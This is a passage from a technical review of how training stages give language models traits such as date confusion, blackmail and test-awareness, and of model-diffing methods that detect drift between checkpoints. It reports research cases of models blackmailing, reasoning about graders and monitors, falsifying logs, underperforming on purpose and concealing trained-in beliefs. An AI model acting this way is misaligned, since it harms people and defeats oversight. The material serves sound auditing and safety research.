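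Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and a possible reason for it. They saved checkpoints during fine-tuning, asked them 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the models' positions early. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on real chatbot conversations, the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was near its peak after 9% of SFT.

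Preference training on a standard dataset usually had less effect, because the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets expressed nearly the same values. One method still moved answers on climate change by 27 points towards support. When Bhatia and colleagues used pairs that clearly differed in values, preference training changed the models' positions. A stage that appears to have no effect may therefore have one with different data.

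### Swapping prompts and answers between Gemini and Olmo

Google DeepMind looked inside the SFT stage in a follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026). The team had found that filtering bad examples out of the SFT data often failed to remove the corresponding behaviour, and wanted to know why. It studied three traits that Gemini 3 Flash had after SFT:

- **Date confusion:** the model doubts that it is really 2026. The team asked it to summarise documents dated 2026, using 800 prompts, and counted how often it expressed doubt.
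- **Blackmail:** the model blackmails someone in a highly contrived scenario that gives it the opportunity.
- **Negative emotion:** the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. A grading model scored the intensity from 0 to 10.

The method requires a second training pipeline whose finished model lacks the traits, and the team chose Olmo 3's. It took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and made several datasets that differed only in the answers. One kept the original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote the answers for one of the other datasets. The team then trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash separately on each dataset. The table compares two of these siblings with the model trained on Gemini's own SFT data.

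| SFT data for Gemini 3 Flash | Date confusion | Blackmail | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini prompts, Gemini answers | Present | Present | Present |
| Olmo prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro answers | Present | Present | Reduced |
| Olmo prompts, Olmo answers | Absent | Absent | Reduced |

All three models started from the same pretrained weights, so pretraining alone did not determine the first two traits, date confusion and blackmail. Both traits persisted after the change to Olmo's prompts, so Gemini's prompts were not needed to produce them. The traits disappeared only when the answers changed too. The model that writes the answers acts as a teacher, and Gemini 3 Flash had inherited these traits from its teacher. With Kimi or GLM as the teacher, its scores also tended to follow the teacher's.

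Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed, and which teacher answered them made little difference. The trait's cause therefore seems to involve Gemini's original prompts or the answers to them, but the team did not investigate further. Pretraining may also contribute, because after both base models were trained on the same Olmo data, Olmo's showed significantly less negative emotion than Gemini's.

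Olmo is a weak comparison for blackmail because it almost never recognised the opportunity, probably for lack of capability. But after training on Olmo's answers, Gemini 3 Flash recognised the opportunity only slightly less often, and it was less likely to resort to blackmail when it did. A loss of ability therefore does not explain the whole fall in blackmail.

### Why replacing answers worked and deleting them did not

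The team then mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers in one dataset. When the team randomly chose which prompts each model answered, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the answers. Blackmail varied more and seemed to require fewer Gemini answers.

The team then chose prompts by their content. For date confusion, it targeted the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, it targeted the 540 where either answer involved role-play. Both traits followed the same pattern:

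| Answers to the targeted prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Present |
| Olmo | Gemini | Absent |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini | Present |
| None (prompts deleted) | Olmo | Absent |

Replacing 5% to 7% of Gemini's answers with Olmo's removed each trait, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. After deletion, the model still has to generalise from the thousands of Gemini answers that remain, which may contain milder forms of the same behaviour. Replacement gives it direct examples of behaving differently.

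Another explanation is that the model infers from its training data what sort of assistant would have written all of it. The remaining Gemini answers may still fit an assistant that doubts the date, even if none mentions a date. The team sees the smooth effect of random mixing as mild evidence for this view, but its experiments do not settle the question.

The role-play answers were enough to produce blackmail when every other answer came from Olmo, but when every other answer came from Gemini, the model learned to blackmail without them. A developer who ran only the replacement experiment might blame those 540 examples and expect deleting them to fix the problem.

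Standard training data attribution methods can miss the data that caused a trait. They usually estimate what would happen if a few examples were missing from the training data. If the remaining examples would still produce the trait, the estimated effect of each example is close to zero, even though the examples are responsible together. Swapping answers lets a developer change a much larger share of the data while keeping the prompts the same.

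Deleting training data can work when the data reward the fault directly. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studies OLMo 2 7B, which began to comply with some harmful requests during preference training with DPO. For example, the checkpoints from before and after DPO both refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but when the prompt also set a 50-word limit, only the later checkpoint complied.

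Xiao and Aranguri averaged the difference in activations between complying and refusing answers, and ranked the 378,000 preference pairs by how closely each pair matched this average. They then edited the data and repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint. Deleting the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%, but slightly reduced mathematics performance.

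Many of the top pairs appeared mislabelled, with a harmful answer preferred to a refusal. Twenty models had generated the answers in the dataset, and leaving out those from the four most problematic models reduced harmful answers by 84%. As with Gemini, the behaviour was partly explained by which models had written the training data.

### Subliminal learning

A teacher can also pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls, and the teacher then continues sequences of random-looking numbers. The researchers discard answers that contain anything other than numbers. They fine-tune a student on the rest without the system prompt, and the student often starts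 naming owls as its favourite animal.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, this worked when the teacher and student started from the same base model. They also gave a mathematical argument for why this matters. As *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) summarises their theorem, if a student starts from the teacher's initial weights, a sufficiently small step towards imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student further from the teacher, as measured by the loss that trained the teacher.

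A simplified version shows why. Suppose a teacher has weights θ_0 + τ, where τ is a small change from the shared ancestor θ_0. Let J be the matrix of how much each output on the training text responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the ancestor's by about Jτ. If the student starts at θ_0 and takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

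δ = η JᵀJτ

where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

τ · δ = η ‖Jτ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is a square, so it cannot be negative. The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, even if the text consists only of numbers. If the teacher changed through one small gradient step on a loss that rewards liking owls, the student's step cannot increase that loss either. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs respond to the weights through a different matrix, so the overlap is no longer a square and can be negative.

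The argument covers only small steps and allows an overlap of zero, so it does not guarantee that the student will noticeably prefer owls. It also does not directly cover a teacher that prefers owls only because of its system prompt, since the teacher's weights have not changed and τ is zero. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that in this case the student learns a direction in activation space that imitates the prompt's effect.

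The strength of the transfer depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer peaked at an intermediate LoRA adapter rank (the number of directions in which the adapter can change each weight matrix) and vanished when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, but found that transfer declined steadily as the rank increased. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights also transferred the preference when they used far more data, so the transfer is not just an artefact of LoRA.

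Whether a trait appears can also depend on the system prompt used in testing. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student trained with a ChatGPT system prompt named wolves in 97.9% of answers under the same prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. A developer looking for an inherited trait should therefore test the student with both the system prompt used in training and the one used in the product.

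### Could subliminal learning explain Gemini's traits?

Google DeepMind considers its results evidence against subliminal learning as the explanation. The student, Gemini 3 Flash, and the teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had different initial weights, but date confusion and blackmail still transferred. The students also showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail, which simple copying would not predict.

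Other experiments also suggest that different initial weights are a serious obstacle to transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that three animal preferences did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. A Qwen teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated instructions, and a student from the same model became better at counting after training on those answers. A student from a different base model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as its control at 9.3%. Nemotron was able to learn the skill, since it reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

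However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared starting point is not strictly necessary for a trait to transfer. They fine-tuned small Pythia models (the teachers) to prefer particular animals, then trained other models (the students) on numbers the teachers produced. When teacher and student came from the same pretrained model, 97% of students preferred the animal more strongly than any control did, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both initial weights and data order, 19% of students did so, and the median increase among them was only 0.8 points.

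In a second set-up, the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied probabilities for every next token. Preferences again transferred between models, but sharing an ancestor did not consistently strengthen the transfer. Gemini 3 Flash learned from complete answers written by its teacher, which is closer to the numbers experiment. Different initial weights therefore make subliminal learning an unlikely explanation for Gemini's traits, but do not rule it out.

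In the swapping experiments, too, the influential data were related to the traits. Answers about dates had the most influence on date confusion, and role-play answers could produce blackmail. Feng and colleagues describe a similar dispute over phantom transfer, in which a preference passes between different base models through ordinary text, even after the text is filtered. Later work found that the filtered text still contained subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models could often identify. Gemini's answers may contain such traces too.

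An inherited trait can also outlast the model that first had it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed traits through ten generations of students, each trained on the previous one's output. Internal measures of the traits dropped sharply in the first generation and then more slowly. A developer tracing a fault to its origin may therefore need checkpoints of both the teachers and the deployed model's ancestors.

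### A trait that grew during reinforcement learning

Some traits do change after SFT. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, March 2026) examines successive checkpoints of the o3 model from reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. In the paper, "metagaming" means reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring that lie outside the task's scenario.

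Over this part of training, the share of answers that mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests but stayed at zero in capability tests. The broader category of metagaming increased in both kinds of test. More recent training runs showed a similar increase, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

Longer reasoning does not fully explain the change. In a test where the model could falsify logs, metagaming increased steadily while reasoning length stayed roughly constant. The change also depended on the incentives in the test. In one test of deliberate underperformance, reasoning about being evaluated increased when a high score would block the model's deployment, but not when a low score would. A developer who used only the second version would have missed the change.

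The model's rate of misaligned actions did not follow the same trend. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, the rate ended close to where it started. Later alignment training had mixed effects. Between the last of these checkpoints and the deployed o3, metagaming in the log test fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. But in the underperformance test, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

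A fall in written metagaming is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned to stop mentioning it. During training, words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" also came to refer to oversight outside the scenario, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these new meanings. A keyword search based on an early checkpoint would have undercounted the trait in later ones. Tools that amplify small differences between checkpoints might give an earlier warning.

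These checkpoints show when metagaming increased, but not which part of reinforcement learning was responsible. To find out, OpenAI would have to fork an early checkpoint and train it with different tasks or rewards. Google DeepMind found similar awareness of tests in its SFT-only and production Gemini models, but this doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding. A teacher model could have acquired the habit through reinforcement learning and passed it to the new model through the SFT data.

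### Several sufficient causes and the cost of finding them

Changing one ingredient at a time can fail when either of two would produce the same trait. Suppose the hypothetical assistant's SFT data contain invented citations, and its reinforcement learning rewards answers that cite sources. The developer trains four siblings:

| SFT data | Reinforcement learning reward | Answers with invented citations |
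|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 8% |
| Corrected | Original | 7% |
| Original | Corrected | 8% |
| Corrected | Corrected | 1% |

Only the last row shows that both ingredients matter, since the second and third rows alone would suggest that neither matters much. Blackmail in Gemini may have causes of this kind, because almost every set of prompts the team tried affected it. Adding Gemini's answers to 89 prompts where one of the models had refused a request raised the blackmail rate, even though these answers made up less than 1% of the data.

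The number of training runs needed to test every combination grows quickly. Five ingredients, each either original or changed, give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and three seeds for each would take 96 runs. Google DeepMind limited the compute by training on 10,000 prompts and guessing which groups of prompts might matter. It planned four runs for most groups. This approach could still have missed a cause that nobody thought to test.

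Cheaper methods can narrow the search before any retraining. Once Xiao and Aranguri had built their activation measure, ranking the whole DPO dataset cost about $30 in compute, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model judge. Each test of a ranking then required another DPO run.

Causes in pretraining are the hardest to test, because an experiment that starts from the finished base model leaves them in place. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes earlier research in which adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI to pretraining or the stage after it increased misaligned behaviour. If such documents and a teacher model used later in training could each produce the same trait, correcting the teacher's answers might not remove it. To test the documents' effect, the developer would have to fork the model before it was trained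 on them and repeat the rest of the training without them. Even one such run could cost more than several experiments on the later stages.

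## Finding behavioural differences between two checkpoints

Retraining can test what caused a trait only after the developer has noticed it. A developer who suspects drift but can't describe it first has to find out whether anything changed and, if so, what. Several methods do this by comparing two checkpoints' answers, or the probabilities they assign to each token, without examining their activations.

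### A test with known precision

The simplest comparison is to ask both models the same questions and measure how often each shows some behaviour. The result means little unless the developer also knows how much the rates vary when the model has not changed, and how large a change the test could have missed. Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026) describes a way to measure both.

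Kaplan tested two open models, one that can reason before it answers (Qwen3.5-9B) and one that does not (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct). The most informative set had 30 questions about self-interest, each in six paraphrases. These tested whether a model declines options that would give it more resources, access or influence than its task needs. Other sets covered harmful requests and acceptance of human oversight. A separate language model classified each answer as aligned or not.

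Kaplan paired the two models' answers by question, so differences in difficulty between questions largely cancel. Paraphrases of one question tend to get similar answers, so the analysis treats the 30 questions as the independent units, not the 180 paraphrases.

In the null test, each of 40 combinations of model and settings answered every question twice. The two self-interest results typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers and little came from the classifier, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the classifier would.

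Kaplan then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning both models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers. The reference was a sibling trained on the same questions with only correct answers. This choice matters because even correct medical advice changed the models. After training on it, Qwen with its reasoning switched off refused harmful requests 31 percentage points less often.

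The smallest drift that the test has an 80% chance of detecting is

(1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

where 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level and 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of success. With reasoning on, the comparison between the 75%-harmful version of Qwen and the reference could detect a drift of 3.2 points, which implies a standard error of 1.14. Halving the detectable drift would take four times as many questions.

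The measured drift in that comparison was −1.2 points, too small to count as a detection. A 90% confidence interval gives a more useful result:

−1.2 ± 1.645 × 1.14 = −3.1 to +0.7

The developer can therefore rule out a drift of more than about 3 points in either direction, which they could not do from a report of "no significant change" alone.

### Drift hidden by reasoning

The bound holds only for the settings tested. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the same weights gave aligned answers 30 points less often than the reference. The table shows Qwen's drift on self-interest at each level of contamination. The last row shows how far its activations had moved along a direction associated with power-seeking, as a percentage of the movement at 100% harmful data.

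| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift with reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Drift with reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Internal reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers showed no detectable drift until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, they drifted steadily, along with the internal reading. Llama behaved like Qwen with reasoning off, drifting by 19 points when 75% of the training answers were harmful.

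Any kind of fine-tuning can shift the internal reading. The shift from training on correct advice was about twice the additional shift from harmful content, although the correct advice did not make Qwen's answers more self-interested. A developer who saw only the internal reading could therefore mistake a harmless update for a dangerous one. Comparing the updated model with a sibling trained on harmless data avoids this mistake.

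A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the drift. At 75% harmful data, allowing 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift from 21 points to 5, even though the limit usually cut the reasoning off. Replacing the reasoning with filler, either repeated dots or a repeated sentence, left about 15 points of drift, compared with 23 for no reasoning in the same experiment. The filler's effect is less certain, because only one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning had an interval that excluded zero.

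The model showed little sign of reasoning its way to a selfish conclusion and then concealing it. When 75% of the training data was harmful, the classifier rated 94.8% of the reasoning and 95.1% of the answers as aligned. Kaplan suggests either that the training mainly changed how Qwen answers without reasoning first, because the medical examples contained no reasoning, or that reasoning lets its earlier safety training take effect again. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would test the first explanation.

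Only one of the two models could reason, and most levels of contamination had only one training run. Readings also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which affects the row with reasoning on. None of this could account for a 29-point gap between two settings of the same weights. A developer comparing checkpoints should test them with reasoning on and off, since a change in the serving layer can remove the reasoning that was hiding a drift. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped reasoning at the low setting in Huang's comparison.

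A fixed set of questions can also detect differences only in the behaviours it covers, and averaging the scores can hide those differences. In a preliminary run, Kaplan measured seven kinds of behaviour. The fully harmful fine-tune lowered the average score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, even though the self-interest score had worsened by about 18 points.

### Agents that write their own prompts

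A language model can be used to look for unexpected changes. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) describes an agent that compares two models without being told what differs. It starts from one everyday request, such as a request for a haiku, then writes its own prompts and asks each model for up to five answers at a time. When it sees a pattern, it tries new prompts to find out where the pattern holds. After at most ten rounds, it reports either one difference and the conditions under which it occurs, or no difference.

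The agent is instructed to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. This is necessary because small samples can show differences by chance. Suppose two identical models each use a certain phrase in half their answers. If each model gives five answers, the chance that the phrase appears in all five from one and none from the other is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. An agent that checked 100 such independent habits would have an 18% chance of seeing at least one false difference this large. Repeating the test on new prompts would expose most of these false differences.

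Google DeepMind ran the agent from 50 different starting prompts, or seeds, for each pair of models. When the two models were identical, the agent rarely reported a difference. The team expects that having a separate agent do the final check would reduce false findings further.

The agent found differences between successive Gemini models that a standard benchmark would be unlikely to cover. When asked for a story about a brave person in some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about a man, often named Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the sex and the name. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes ignored the line breaks in a user's Python code and so missed an indentation error. The team spot-checked the findings but did not measure how many important differences the agent missed.

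The team tested the agent by planting differences with hidden instructions that applied only to certain prompts. The agent was better at identifying what had changed than which prompts triggered the change. In one successful case, the model was told to answer in French if the prompt was under 30 words, and the agent placed the switch between 175 and 180 characters. Another instruction was to use British spelling if the prompt contained a spelling mistake. None of the 50 starting prompts contained one, and in one run the agent reported only a difference in how the models answered "Are you Gemini?".

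The team also compared the agent with a nearly identical one that could question only the changed model. For this test, the team planted subtler changes, such as answers about 10% longer or a different indentation width in Python code. The agent with both models scored higher in almost every case. In one run, it found the changed indentation, while the single-model agent reported that the model named nearly every cat and dog Barnaby, which may well have been true but was not the planted change. A second model helps the agent discard peculiarities that both models share.

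### The assumption the agent missed

Google DeepMind also tried the agent on a model organism, a model trained to have a known behaviour so that researchers can test whether a method finds it. The model was a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume that its user is female. The agent did not report this assumption. It reported that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter and plainer answers, explained less of its working, and was less likely to identify itself as an AI when giving safety advice.

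The team blames the model organism rather than the agent, because fine-tuning had given the model other real differences that were easier to notice. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of the same model, supports part of this defence. It used two other methods and also found that the model's answers were shorter and less detailed. Neither method found the assumption about gender.

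Kempf and colleagues then checked whether the models' answers showed the assumption that the user is female. It appeared when they asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of 1,000 real user prompts seemed likely to bring it out. They sampled 200 answers to each of the 57 from both models. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, and there was no significant difference between the models. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result, so no method could have reliably found the assumption in answers to ordinary prompts.

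This explains why a method limited to ordinary prompts would miss the difference, but Google DeepMind's agent could have asked about weddings. It may have been less likely to do so because each run ends once it has confirmed one difference, so conspicuous changes can use up all 50 runs. A real update could likewise combine a harmless change of style with a rare harmful behaviour. It might help to tell the agent in later runs which differences are already known, or to start those runs from prompts on sensitive subjects.

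One reader of the post pointed out that the fine-tuning examples were short, plain answers, so the change in style was hardly surprising. The reader suggested training the model on its own answers, written after it was told that the user is female. If the agent still failed to find the assumption that the user is female in the resulting model, the model organism's other differences would be a much less convincing explanation for the failure.

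### Describing differences in a fixed set of answers

Kempf and colleagues mainly asked whether finding differences in answers requires specialised tools. They collected two models' answers to the same 1,000 user prompts. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, software groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group.

The alternative is to run every answer through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and use a sparse autoencoder to separate Llama's activations into interpretable features. The method then looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Because the features come from Llama, the method doesn't need access to the weights of the models being compared.

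Kempf and colleagues scored the resulting descriptions on 500 new prompts. They measured frequency (how often a description applied) separately from accuracy (how often it pointed to the right model when it applied). With a single combined score, a description that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right can score the same as one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time.

The simpler method performed about as well overall as the feature-based one, and its descriptions were more general. For example, it reported that a new Gemini version organised information in tables, while the feature-based method reported more "|" and "-" characters. In a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the simpler one detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The feature-based method was more accurate on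 the two Gemini versions (72% compared with 63%), so it may still be useful for small differences in style.

A language model asked how two models differ can always produce a plausible list, so each description needs a test that can reject it. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test. One language model is given about 20 pairs of answers on a topic and describes how the two models that wrote them differ. Another is given the description and the two models' answers to new prompts, without being told which model wrote each answer, and scores how well each answer fits the description. A description passes only if these scores separate the two models by more than chance would explain, after a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass to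 5%.

The method recovered all 36 personas that the team had planted through instructions, in each of four runs. Those were strong and widespread changes. Three modified open models made a harder test:

| Change to the model | Descriptions that passed on personality prompts | On prompts about people and other entities |
|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 | 108 of 135 | 25 of 50 |
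| Editing ten facts in the weights | 41 of 135 | 37 of 50 |
| Training to forget Harry Potter | 0 of 135 | 10 of 50 |

The edited model often brought up Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union in unrelated answers. One of the edited facts concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the edits had probably affected more than the facts they targeted. A standard personality test based on yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change.

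The last row shows how much the result depends on the prompts. A developer who used only the personality prompts would have concluded that the model was unchanged apart from Harry Potter, even though it had also become slightly worse at completing facts about other subjects. Pope and colleagues also warn that a description can pass even if parts of it are false, because it only has to help tell the models apart, and one accurate clause may be enough to do that.

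### Amplifying the difference

Finding rare behaviours by comparing sampled answers takes too many samples. Comparing the two checkpoints' token probabilities provides more information, because these can differ even when the sampled answers are the same.

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) uses these probabilities to exaggerate an update. If ℓ_before and ℓ_after are the scores, or logits, that the two checkpoints give each possible next token after the same text, the amplified scores are

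ℓ_amplified = ℓ_after + α(ℓ_after − ℓ_before)

where α sets the strength. At α = 0 this is ordinary sampling from the later checkpoint. At α = 1 it applies the change a second time. The program chooses a token using the amplified scores, adds it to the text, runs both checkpoints again and repeats.

A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so adding scores means multiplying probabilities:

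p_amplified(x) ∝ p_after(x) × [p_after(x) / p_before(x)]^α

If the update made a token ten times as likely, setting α = 1 multiplies its probability by ten again, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

Suppose the model can do only two things, comply with a harmful request or refuse it, and an update raises the probability of complying from 0.01% to 1%. The odds of complying, meaning its probability divided by that of refusing, rise from about 0.0001 to 0.0101, a factor of 101. At α = 1 the amplified odds are

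0.0101 × 101 = 1.02

which is a probability of about 50%. A developer would need about 100 answers from the updated model to expect one harmful case, but only two from the amplified model.

Goodfire tested whether this method could give early warning of a change during training, using OLMo 2 1B as it went through reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Before this stage, the model refused one request for a hurtful remark about a birthday party in all 50,000 attempts. By the end, it complied about once in 100. After 5% of the training, it still refused in all 50,000 attempts with ordinary sampling, but complied in 1 in 25 answers with α = 20. After 30% of the training, it complied in 1 in 300 answers with ordinary sampling.

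The developer could therefore have seen this change long before the run finished. But the evidence comes from one prompt, and many of the answers were mild insults. Goodfire also does not report how often amplification produces harmful answers to prompts that the finished model still refuses, so a developer can't know how many early warnings would be false alarms. Amplifying the difference between two siblings trained on the same harmless data with different seeds would give a useful comparison.

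Amplification also helped when only a small part of the training data was harmful. When 5% of the data was bad medical advice, a small Llama model gave harmful answers to a question about marriage roughly once in 10,000 attempts, and amplification at α = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30. Developers have since adopted the method, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes its use in that model's pre-release audit.

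### Why an amplified rate is not a real rate

The amplified rate depends on α, which the developer chooses. In the two-outcome example, the real rate after the update is 1%, but the amplified rate is 9% at α = 0.5, 50% at α = 1 and 99% at α = 2. In the OLMo experiment, the model never complied in 50,000 ordinary attempts, so its real rate of compliance was probably below 0.006%. The amplified rate was 4%, more than 600 times higher. Goodfire therefore presents the method as a way to find behaviours, not to measure how common they are.

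Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found a way to work back to the real rate in some cases. Their method is for failures that fine-tuning has made rarer, so it amplifies in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model (α = −1) through the base model (α = 0) and beyond.

In one example, they had fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write code that compares passwords without leaking information through its running time. The unsafe version was so rare that 2,000 answers usually contained none. At α = 4.5 it appeared in 124 of 1,024 answers, or 12%. If the logarithm of the failure rate changes at a constant slope s as α changes, the rate at another point β is

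P(β) = P(4.5) × exp[(β − 4.5)s]

With a slope of 1.5, chosen here for illustration, the estimated rate would be 0.014% for the base model and 0.003% for the fine-tuned one. Reichherzer and colleagues estimate the slope from the token probabilities of failures they have already sampled, so they don't need to measure the rate at several strengths.

The constant slope is an assumption. The log odds of a choice between two tokens change in exact proportion to α, but a whole answer involves many choices, and no failure rate can exceed 100%. The method therefore uses a strength at which failures are common but their rate has not begun to level off. In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, and the method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000. It requires a precise definition of the failure and an automatic check for it, so a developer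 can use it only after finding the fault.

### Reading the probabilities without sampling

Amplification can reveal a change in probability only if the change shows up in readable text. Suppose an update makes a revealing word 1,000 times as likely, but only from one in a billion to one in a million. With only two possible outcomes, the word would still appear only about once in 1,000 attempts at α = 1, and about half the time at α = 2. A large α also exaggerates every other difference between the models, and the text can become incoherent before α is high enough for the word to appear.

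*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares two models without generating any text. The method runs both models on the first 30 tokens of existing texts, usually about 1,000 random web pages. At every position, it subtracts the earlier model's score for each possible next token from the later model's, and records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. The tokens that appear most often in these lists indicate what the fine-tuning was about, even though the web pages are unrelated to it. Both models must divide text into the same tokens, and the developer needs their scores for the whole vocabulary, which most commercial interfaces don't provide.

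The method can detect some traits that are not visible in the training data. Kocher and colleagues applied it to a model that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences alone, as in the subliminal learning experiments. The most common token was " cats", and " kitten" and " kitty" were also among the top six.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what automated graders reward, and then trained to conceal them. One was that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense in the dish, and another concerned code in the programming language Kotlin. "Kotlin" and "chocolate" were both among the top eight tokens, and Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to at least a third of the beliefs.

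They had the list of beliefs when they made these matches. An auditor without it might not know which tokens to follow up, because uninformative ones such as "1" and "XYZ" also appear near the top. The reference text also affects which tokens appear. Multilingual text brought up names of colours, which pointed to a belief about answers in Spanish, while school mathematics problems brought up "odds", which pointed to one about probabilities.

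When fine-tuning changes several things at once, the tokens for all of them end up in one list. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues also tried grouping tokens that rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and code comments, this gave one group about baking and another about programming, which wrongly included "Cake". A third group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

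They also measured whether the tokens helped an AI agent work out what a model had been trained on. The agent could question both models, and it did better with the token list than without it. The list also helped more than the results of a method that reads activations, even when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as text about baking.

After getting a list of tokens, the developer still has most of the diagnosis to do. If "chocolate" is on the list, the developer has a reason to ask both models for recipes, but doesn't yet know whether the changed model adds chocolate, avoids it or only mentions it more often. Ordinary sampling on recipe prompts can answer that and measure how often the behaviour occurs.

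## Comparing internal features with a shared dictionary

A developer with the weights of two related models can compare their activations as well as their answers, which may reveal a change that rarely appears in sampled answers. Researchers make the activations readable by translating them into features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept.

### Sparse dictionaries

At every token, a layer of a language model produces a vector, often of several thousand numbers. A single number rarely corresponds to a concept, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has numbers and spreads each concept over many of them. But only a few concepts are relevant to any one token. A sparse autoencoder relies on this to learn a dictionary of directions d_1, d_2 and so on, and rebuilds each activation vector x from a few of them:

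x̂ = c + Σ f_j d_j

Here c is a constant vector and f_j is the strength of feature j, which is zero for most features on most tokens. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_j ‖d_j‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, keeps most of the strengths at zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Because the features aren't chosen in advance, a researcher or a language model names each one afterwards by reading the texts on which it is strongest. The name is therefore a hypothesis. One way to test it is steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model generates text. If adding a "refusal" feature makes the model refuse harmless requests, the name is probably right.

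### One dictionary for two models

Separate dictionaries for two models would be hard to match up, because chance affects which features each training run finds. The crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for both. The two models read the same text, and a single set of strengths f_j has to reconstruct the activations of both. Each feature has a direction a_j in the base model and a direction b_j in the fine-tuned one. If x and y are the two models' activations, the loss is

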